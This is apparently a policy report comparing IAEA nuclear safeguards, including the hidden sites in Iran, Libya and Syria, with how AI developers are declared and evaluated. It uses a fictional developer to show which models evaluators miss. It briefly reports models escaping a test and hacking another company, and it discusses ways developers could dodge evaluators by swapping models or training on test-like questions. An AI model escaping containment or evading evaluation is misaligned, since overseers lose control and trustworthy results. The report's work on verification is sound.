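| Research and manufacturing without nuclear material | No general duty to report | Reports, and access to settle questions |

The agency could adopt the measures in the middle column quickly. In 1995, for example, the Board accepted Blix's plan to take environmental samples during ordinary inspections. For the other measures, the agency's staff drafted a protocol, and the Board set up a committee open to all member states to negotiate it. The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved its text in May.

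### What states must report

Article 2 of the Protocol requires states to declare much more than the old nuclear material accounts covered. States must give the location, status and estimated capacity of their uranium mines and ore-processing plants. They must also report large stocks of uranium that is not yet pure enough to fall under the main accounting rules, as well as certain exempted material and nuclear waste. These requirements cover the kind of domestically produced uranium that Iraq had used.

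The state must give inspectors a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including its use and, if the use doesn't make them obvious, its contents. Inspectors can ask about a building that appears in a satellite image but not on the map, or one that uses far more electricity than its stated purpose requires.

The Protocol also covers work that may come years before any uranium enters a plant. A state must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it. The fuel cycle is the chain of work from mining uranium to disposing of used fuel. For privately run research, the duty covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain wastes. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about this work, since a government may not know everything its companies are doing.

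A separate list covers 15 kinds of manufacturing and related work, about half of them connected with enrichment, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes. The state must report where this work takes place and on what scale. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and confirm imports if the agency asks.

Rosenthal and colleagues point out that these lists include no dual-use items (goods with both nuclear and other uses) related to the fuel cycle or weapons work. A state could therefore buy a precision machine tool for a secret centrifuge workshop, and the Protocol would not require the buyer or the seller to report the purchase.

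### Where inspectors may go

The Protocol gives inspectors a new kind of visit, complementary access. They may not use it to verify the wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so they cannot routinely visit every mine and factory it lists. The permitted reasons for a visit depend on the location.

| Place | Grounds for access |
|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | To check selectively that nothing undeclared is there |
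| Mines and other declared places with nuclear material | To check selectively that nothing undeclared is there |
| Closed-down nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are out of use |
| Declared research or manufacturing without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency |
| Anywhere else in the country | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples |

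Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Two hours may be long enough to remove documents or a small machine, but cleaning away every microscopic particle is much harder. Short notice is therefore most useful when inspectors can also take samples.

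If the agency has a question about a state's declaration, it must usually let the state explain before it asks for access. It can skip this step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. At most declared places, inspectors can look around, take samples and use radiation detectors. Elsewhere in the country, they begin with environmental samples and can use other methods only if the results do not settle the question. If a state cannot provide access to a place in this second group, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at neighbouring locations or by other means.

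The Protocol also allows "managed access", which lets a state protect trade secrets, information useful for making weapons, or the safety and security of a site. A company might cover a machine or turn off a computer screen before inspectors arrive. But the arrangements must still let inspectors establish that nothing undeclared is there. Covering a commercial centrifuge to hide its shape may be acceptable, but refusing to let inspectors take wipe samples from the floor around it could defeat the purpose of the visit.

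Samples from a named location help only if the agency already has some idea where to look. The Protocol therefore provides for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect material such as air, water or soil across a large region to look for signs of an unknown plant. But the agency may not do this until the Board approves the method and its procedures, which it still had not done a quarter of a century after the Protocol was adopted.

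### Objections and compromises

Many of the limits in the Protocol were concessions to states that feared too much intrusion. In the second volume of their history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) list constitutional limits, the scope of access and the protection of information among the main issues in the negotiations.

Concerns about sovereignty were partly legal, because governments could open their own laboratories but did not necessarily have the power to search private property or demand a company's research plans. The weaker duty to report private research and the option of using neighbouring locations accommodated these limits. The agency gave up more when it dropped a proposal to verify certain imports.

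Countries with large nuclear industries also worried about trade secrets and cost. Managed access eased some of the concern about secrets, and the Board endorsed rules for protecting confidential information, which it reviews periodically. Germany was reluctant to support stronger safeguards because of the burden on its industry. According to a study that Rosenthal and colleagues cite, it changed its position only after US President Bill Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl. Developing countries feared that more spending on safeguards would leave less for the technical assistance they received from the agency.

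The agency later reduced some routine inspections in states where it had found no sign of undeclared activity. According to Hooper, the deadline for detecting the diversion of plutonium in used fuel went from three months to one year. The agency can check the fuel less often if it has good evidence that the state has no secret plant ready to extract the plutonium.

States without nuclear weapons also objected to unequal treatment, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards. All five agreed to adopt at least some of the Protocol's measures. The United States accepted all of them, but reserved the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. China and Russia accepted only measures relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. These promises left the basic inequality in place, but Rosenthal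 and colleagues believe the Protocol could not have won approval without them.

The largest concession was to make the Protocol voluntary. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may decline to sign, but if it signs, it must accept every measure, according to the foreword to Veritas' copy of the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, reports that Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for safeguards. South Africa supports universal adoption but accepts that each state may choose.

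### Evaluating a whole country

The agency began to evaluate each country as a whole, because the extra information would be of little use if inspectors continued to judge each facility separately. Each building in Iraq's programme might have had an innocent explanation, but together they gave Iraq a way to build a bomb.

A team combines the state's declarations, inspectors' measurements and observations, and information from outside sources, including scientific papers, news reports, trade records, satellite images and material from other governments. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

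The analysts use a "physical model" of the nuclear fuel cycle, which the agency developed with outside experts. It describes every known process for turning uranium ore into weapons material, along with the equipment, materials and other signs of each. If a state says it has no enrichment programme but its researchers publish papers on high-speed rotors and its companies import special steel, the model helps the analysts see that these facts may be connected.

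The team also checks whether the state's own figures are consistent with each other. Suppose a country reports that its mines produced 300 tons of uranium in a year, that 240 tons went to exports and fuel plants, and that its stocks grew by 20 tons. That would leave 40 tons unaccounted for, four times the amount of natural uranium that the agency considers significant for a bomb. The gap might come from a clerical error or an undeclared conversion plant, and the agency would need to find out which.

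The agency would first ask the state for an explanation, and could then compare more records, request complementary access or take samples. Senior officials review each evaluation and agree on follow-up. If the agency cannot rule out diversion or undeclared activity, it is supposed to inform the Board promptly. Hooper considers the written evaluations a major change in themselves, because the safeguards department had never systematically documented the reasons for its conclusions.

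If the evaluation finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. It draws this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For states without a Protocol, the agency can still investigate suspicious information, but its formal conclusion covers only declared material.

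The broader conclusion is worded more firmly than the evidence supports. The agency draws it when its assessment finds no evidence to the contrary, which does not prove that nothing is hidden. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, more accurately describes the finding as "no indication" of undeclared material or activities. Its value depends on how thoroughly the agency has looked.

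### How many states the system covers

Adoption was slow at first, with only eight Additional Protocols in force in late 1999 and 32 in April 2003. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with one in force, including 138 that also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

For 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, the same number as in 2024, and was still evaluating another 63. A state may lack the conclusion for reasons other than suspicious behaviour. In Ukraine, for instance, the war has prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, but the agency has found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

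Many states that declare little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual safeguards procedures. This saves money if the declaration is true, but leaves the agency few ways to find out if it is false. The Board tightened the standard text more than 20 years ago, but some states still use the old version, and the agency cannot draw any safeguards conclusion for them.

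At the end of 2024, 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. They include some with substantial nuclear programmes, such as Brazil and Iran. Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

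## How hidden nuclear sites were found, and which lessons apply to AI

In the years after the Board approved the Additional Protocol, secret nuclear work came to light in Iran, Libya and Syria. All three had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the IAEA was inspecting their declared material while the secret work went on. Iran appears three times in the table because its sites came to light at different times and in different ways.

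| Discovery | What the state hid | For how long | What first revealed it | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: Natanz and earlier centrifuge work | An enrichment plant under construction and secret centrifuge tests | About 18 years of centrifuge work | An exile group's press conference in 2002 | Uranium particles that contradicted Iran's account |
| Iran: Fordow | An enrichment plant inside a mountain | At least two years, probably longer | Western intelligence, followed by Iran's letter to the IAEA in 2009 | Checks of the design, and signs that building began earlier than Iran said |
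| Iran: four older locations | Uranium processing, weapons-related tests and storage | Up to about 20 years | Israeli intelligence, including documents seized in 2018 | Uranium particles at three of the four |
| Libya | Imported uranium, centrifuges and a bomb design | About 20 years | Intelligence on its supplier, then Libya's own admission in 2003 | An inventory of the programme and leads to other buyers |
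| Syria: Dair Alzour | A reactor, a fuel plant and a store of fuel | About 6 years for the reactor, more than 18 for the fuel | Israeli intelligence, made public by an air strike in 2007 | Uranium particles, the reactor's cooling system and 73 tonnes of uranium metal |

None of the five discoveries began with the inspectors' own work.

### Where the leads came from

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the public controversy over Iran began in August 2002, when an exile group, the National Council of Resistance on Iran, said Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. Some of the group's information proved accurate, and the United States already knew about at least some of this work. The IAEA had worried that Iran was withholding information but had never found a violation. Its inspectors visited the sites in February 2003.

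Iran did not yet have to report the plant it was building at Natanz, because it accepted the rule on early design information only in February 2003 and the old 180-day deadline applied until then. In March 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old deadline, and it later used this to justify not reporting Fordow earlier. The IAEA holds that a state cannot drop the newer rule on its own. Iran wrote to the agency about Fordow on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their governments had been watching the site.

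Western intelligence services discovered Libya's secret nuclear programme by penetrating the smuggling network that supplied it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, ran the network and sold centrifuge technology to several countries. In October 2003, when Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya renounced the programme that December and invited the inspectors in.

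In Syria, inspectors received the intelligence too late to see the reactor. The planners of the original safeguards system had expected governments to tell the IAEA about hidden programmes, but Israel chose to bomb the reactor first, in September 2007. The bombing removed the danger but also much of the evidence. The United States gave the agency its intelligence only in April 2008.

### What the inspectors contributed

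Inspectors did much better once they knew where to look. At Natanz in 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium, although Iran said it had not enriched any uranium. Iran blamed contamination on imported parts, and comparison with components from Pakistan later supported most of that explanation. Iran also denied testing centrifuges with uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, and it renovated the building before letting inspectors take samples. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October 2003 Iran admitted the tests.

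The inspectors could also use one country's purchases to investigate another's. In October 2003, Iran gave the IAEA a supposedly full account of its centrifuge work. As inspectors traced the Khan network, partly through Libya's disclosures, they asked Iran about a more advanced centrifuge. In January 2004, Iran admitted that it had drawings of that centrifuge, which it had left out of its October account.

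The investigation in Syria took 18 years and required a change of government. Syria cleared the bombed site and put up a new building before allowing inspectors to visit once, in June 2008. Samples from that visit contained processed uranium, but Syria refused further access, and in 2011 the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three related locations. According to Arms Control Today (2025), particles they found at one location were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

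Bashar al-Assad lost power late that year, and in July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about a store of nuclear material that Syria had never declared. Inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). The total is about seven times the amount the agency considers significant for a bomb. *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that excavation at the bombed site exposed cooling equipment that matched a reactor's.

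Israel and the United States had already been watching one suspected store for two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). But Davenport reports in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) that American officials had described the newly declared material as yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, whereas the inspectors found metal. Officials had made a similar mistake about the enrichment method at Tarmiya in Iraq.

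The inspectors still cannot answer every question. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the reactor "almost completed" but added that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". Britain told the Board in *Syria* (Farrey, 2026) that it was still waiting to learn where the material came from.

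### Whether this is a fair test

These cases are weaker evidence about the Additional Protocol than they seem, because none of the three states had one in force while it was hiding its main facilities. A government with a secret programme has good reason not to sign. Iran later applied the Protocol provisionally, which helped inspectors follow up the Israeli intelligence. In February 2019 they took samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, and found uranium particles. In January 2020 they asked to visit two other locations, but Iran did not let them in until August and September.

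The table also leaves out cases in which inspectors made the first discovery. In North Korea in 1992, their samples showed that the state had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1997, samples from hot cells in Seoul contained traces of plutonium from an experiment that South Korea had never reported. In 2004, the agency's analysts found undeclared work described in papers by Egyptian nuclear scientists. The South Korean and Egyptian experiments were small, and neither country seems to have been close to a weapon.

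In all three cases, the inspectors started from a building they could already enter or a public document. Inspectors have been good at showing that a known laboratory did more than its owners reported, but they have depended on others to tell them where to find secret plants at remote sites.

### Iran after the attacks

Inspectors have since lost most of their access in Iran. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol and the rule on early design information, and it closed its centrifuge workshops to the IAEA. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over the older undeclared locations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22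 June.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Newsday reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction at Karun. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped the inspections again. By early June, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

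Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The IAEA can therefore no longer confirm that Iran's declaration is correct. It estimates that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, containing up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the significant quantity. The agency does not know how much of this uranium survives or where it is. It saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the images do not show what the vehicles carried.

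The agency is even less able to verify that Iran's declarations are complete. It says that until Iran applies the Protocol, it cannot give "credible assurance" that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. It has also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran has made since 2021, so it cannot compare that total with the number at declared plants to see whether any are missing. A secret plant that began with uranium enriched to 60% could also be much smaller than one that began with natural uranium, and so harder to find.

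The new Isfahan plant shows that inspectors learn little from a declaration without access. Iran has declared the plant, but according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors know less about it than they knew about Natanz in 2003.

### What AI lacks

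When the nuclear searches succeeded, they did so because the work left physical traces, used scarce materials and large buildings, and relied on few suppliers. States also had a legal duty to declare much of that work. AI development shares only some of these features.

An AI model is much easier to move than plutonium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a bar of soap. Copying one is also harder to detect. Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so no stocktaking of models, however careful, could reveal the copy.

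Software also leaves no lasting physical trace comparable to uranium particles. The samples from Kalaye Electric exposed Iran even after it had renovated the building, and inspectors in Syria were still finding traces of the programme 17 years after the bombing. A data centre gives off heat and draws power only while it is running. An inspector who arrived years later might find an empty hall and have to rely on electricity bills, old satellite images, job logs and people's memories, some of which the developer controls.

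A large data centre is also less suspicious than a secret plant for separating plutonium. Such a plant has few innocent explanations, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. Companies use large data centres for many ordinary purposes, and the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train an undeclared model at night. Inspectors who find a data centre would still have to establish what its chips are used for.

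Better training methods also reduce the computing developers need to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a model takes 50,000 H100-equivalents 90 days to train, and the computing required falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 1,850 chips, and after five years with about 200. By contrast, a significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kg. Nuclear inspectors have faced a milder version of this problem, since a centrifuge plant needs much less space and power than the electromagnetic plants Iraq was building.

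Managed access also helps less in AI, because the code and training methods an inspector may need to examine are often the company's most valuable secrets. An inspector could remember a useful idea and take it to a competitor. Governments can order a company within their borders to hand over documents and can search its offices with a warrant, which the IAEA could not do in Iran. But these powers are of little use against a project the government itself is running or protecting.

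Finally, no treaty requires states to declare AI models, training runs or data centres. The exile group's disclosure about Iran had consequences because Iran had a safeguards agreement. Inspectors could ask to visit, and the Board could eventually refer the case to the Security Council. If a newspaper revealed a government's secret AI data centre, no international inspector would have the right to visit it.

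### What AI has in its favour

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. A developer can freely copy a model but not the chips that train it, and an hour of chip time spent on one job is not available for another. The chips are also hard to make. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Records of sales and shipments could give inspectors leads, as the Khan network's customers did.

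Large collections of chips are hard to hide while they are running, because somebody has to supply the power and the site has to release the heat. The 50,000 chips in the example would draw 70 megawatts, enough for a small city, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment.

This reply is strong for the largest training runs but weakens as the number of chips falls. The 1,850 chips that could do the same work three years later would need only about 2.6 megawatts, which a large factory might use. Regulators could lower the size at which a developer must report a project, but they would then have many more sites to watch. The chips' advantages are therefore greatest for developers trying to build models more capable than any before, and smallest for those repeating what others did a few years ago.

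Baker, who studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI, concluded in 2023 that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verification would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Researchers would need to develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up an early, incomplete verification system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will. The history of nuclear safeguards supports starting with an incomplete system, since much of what the IAEA gained in the 1990s built on agreements, staff and laboratories it already had.

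### Borrowing individual tools

Whether or not AI needs its own IAEA, some of the agency's methods might be useful. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) took 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing. Krawec assessed how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it required international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three examples in detail and rates their feasibility as high, medium and low.

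The high rating went to a database of public information. The IAEA's system searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear work, and adds new items twice a day. Software labels each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and predicts how relevant it is. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting labels and discarding unneeded items. A similar database for AI development could collect model releases, research papers, patents, leaks and shipping records for computing hardware. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

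Krawec gave voluntary reporting a medium rating. Just as states report more than they must under the IAEA's voluntary trade-reporting scheme, AI developers could voluntarily publish summaries of their computing use, reports of incidents and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. Many already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation might persuade them to add more, but companies would still choose what to include.

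Hardware inventories received the low rating. The AI counterpart of a nuclear plant's stock list would be a confidential list of the chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in each data centre. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely to work soon, because it requires a central body that can make companies report.

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how well it would expose undeclared work. Voluntary reports are easier to obtain than compulsory inventories, but a developer hiding a model can leave it out of a report. Inventories also come from the developer, but they give inspectors something definite to count and compare with manufacturers' sales records. The public database is the only one of the three tools that could draw on sources outside the developer's control. A similar database for nuclear work might have caught Egypt's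 published experiments, but it would probably have missed Syria's reactor, which became public only after the air strike.

Krawec recommends that analysts collect and compare information from public sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks such as inspections. The IAEA evaluates states this way. It makes a false declaration harder to sustain, because the state has to keep several independent kinds of evidence consistent. For AI, the public sources and some voluntary disclosures already exist, but an international inspectorate does not.

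## What AI developers declare and what their evaluators do not see

No international body inspects AI developers, but several governments now require reports from them, and the largest American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors. Most reporting duties begin when a developer releases a model or trains one with more than a set amount of computing power. Much of a developer's work therefore never has to be declared, and an evaluator who tests one model before its release is unlikely to learn about the rest.

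### What developers have to report

| Scheme | Trigger | What the developer does, and when | Who could notice an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Notifies the European Commission within two weeks; signatories of the code also report on each model before release | The Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue; serious incidents | Publishes a report at release; summarises internal risks for the state every three months; reports incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The attorney general, usually after a tip |
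| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost the same as California's | Publishes safety protocols; reports incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, which has no audit to rely on |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Almost the same as California's | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The auditor |
| US government testing | A planned release | Gives the government early access, voluntarily | Unclear, because the framework is secret |
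| White House Accord | Signature by six companies | Sets up internal controls; hires outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | The auditors, if their contracts allow it |

The European Union has the strongest powers to look for omissions. Its AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. About 3,200 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days at 40% of full speed. If the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can designate the model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. But the notification requirement applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, so a company may not have to report a model that it keeps internal.

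A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model above the threshold before releasing it. Because each report covers one model, the office does not receive a list of everything a company has trained.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new "frontier model", defined as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, but lawmakers replaced this with confidential summaries,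 according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The summaries cover only assessments that a company has carried out, so a model that it used only internally and never assessed would not appear in them.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The news site Mission Local reported that the law did not cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked another company (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

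Experts disagree about how well California can check the disclosures it receives. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The critics are closer to the truth about omissions, because officials can question a summary that looks wrong but have no inventory of models to compare it with. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

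New York's law is close to California's, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes two differences in scope. New York exempts universities engaged in research, and its law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers do not need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address risks from internal use, so an auditor has good reason to ask about unreleased models.

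The release reports depend on what counts as deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes third parties who receive it mainly for research, development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, and let research partners work with it, without deploying it under this definition.

Federal testing is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for government review of certain powerful models before release, and officials finished it by 1 August. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials showed the framework to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations have asked the White House to publish it. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell which models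 a company is supposed to submit, or whether it has left one out.

The six signatories of the White House Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. The companies have agreed on January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". How much the auditors can find will depend on their contracts. An auditor hired to examine a company's safety controls for public products may have no right to search for other models.

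Three bills in Congress would go further, though none was law by early December 2026. An earlier text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan) provided for licensed outside organisations to assess the largest developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Those evaluators would be more likely to notice an unreleased model than officials who wait for a company to seek approval.

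### How an evaluation usually works

Most outside assessments use only public information and products. When an evaluator does get early access, it is usually in the weeks before a release. The developer provides a near-final checkpoint through an interface, so the evaluator can send prompts and receive answers but does not get the model's weights. The developer may also supply a version that refuses less often, so the evaluator can measure what the model can do. After a few days or weeks of testing, the evaluator writes up the results, and the developer often includes a summary in its own report on the model.

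Tests can produce precise results, but those results apply only to the checkpoint behind the interface. Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts at a difficult hacking task. If its true success rate were 1%, it would fail every attempt only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1% with the tools and instructions in the test. Another 3,000 attempts would not extend that result to a different model.

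An evaluator who can only send prompts has to trust the developer about which model is answering. The developer could update the model during the test or send some prompts to a different one. The evaluator might notice a large change in the answers, but would probably miss a small one.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Two reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, illustrate this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed an Anthropic risk report that relied substantially on non-public evidence, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the report. For *Independent Assessment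 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted material, so readers knew that evidence was missing but could not judge it.

### One developer's missing items

Larkfield, a fictional developer, is about to release a model called Lark 4. An evaluator tests a near-final checkpoint for three weeks and finds no dangerous skills. The table lists Larkfield's models and computing at the time.

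| What Larkfield has | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|
| Lark 4, near-final checkpoint (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Its answers to test prompts |
| 40 earlier checkpoints of Lark 4 | Nothing |
| Lark 4 as the public will get it, after two more weeks of training | Larkfield's assurance that the changes are minor |
| A version of Lark 4 for a security firm, with few refusals | Nothing |
| Lark 5, a much stronger model that 900 employees use for coding | Nothing |
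| Lark Mini, which learned from Lark 5's answers (4 × 10^25 FLOP) | Nothing |
| Main data centre, 40,000 H100-equivalents | A sentence in Larkfield's safety report |
| Rented cluster abroad, 20,000 H100-equivalents | Nothing |
| Subsidiary's cluster, 8,000 H100-equivalents | Nothing |

Lark 5 is the most serious omission. The test might correctly show that Lark 4 cannot break into a well-defended network, even if Lark 5 could do so in an afternoon. Larkfield does not owe a release report on Lark 5, because no third party can use it. The evaluator would discover the omission from the company's register of models, or from server logs showing heavy staff use of a model the evaluator had never heard of.

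AI developers use some models internally without releasing them. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it had no plans to release Model 2 and that it routinely trained exploratory versions it did not intend to release. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 itself, so it is not an example of an undeclared model.

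The gap between internal and public models can be large. Mills's sources described such a gap at Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a chart that supports their account of Anthropic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the chart includes internal models from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI had already published a similar chart that included one unreleased model. These charts are firmer evidence than anonymous sources, but each company chose which models to include.

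The gap also affects evaluators who track progress across the industry. METR's November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is based on evaluations of public models. If a company uses a stronger model internally for several months before releasing it, an update like this will show the improvement several months late.

A test of Lark 4's near-final checkpoint might show that it refuses to help with chemical weapons, but an earlier checkpoint, from before Larkfield taught the model to refuse, might help anyone who stole it. The test would also miss problems in the training itself. For example, if Larkfield had trained Lark 4 on questions like the evaluator's, the model's good behaviour in the test might not carry over to ordinary use. The list of saved checkpoints, the training logs and the records of training data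 would expose these omissions.

The evaluator has not tested the version that the public will use either. Two weeks of further training could improve the model's coding and weaken its refusals, and connecting it to new tools could let it do things it could not do in the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator could detect further training by checking release records against a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if even one weight does. A different hash would not show whether the change was important, so the evaluator might have to repeat some tests. Illinois requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, which leaves room for argument over what counts as substantial.

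The evaluator might also report that Lark 4's safeguards block nearly all requests for malicious code. That result would not apply to the version for the security firm, or to employees who use Lark models with the safeguards off. Access permissions, configuration files and monitoring logs would show which protections were running and for whom.

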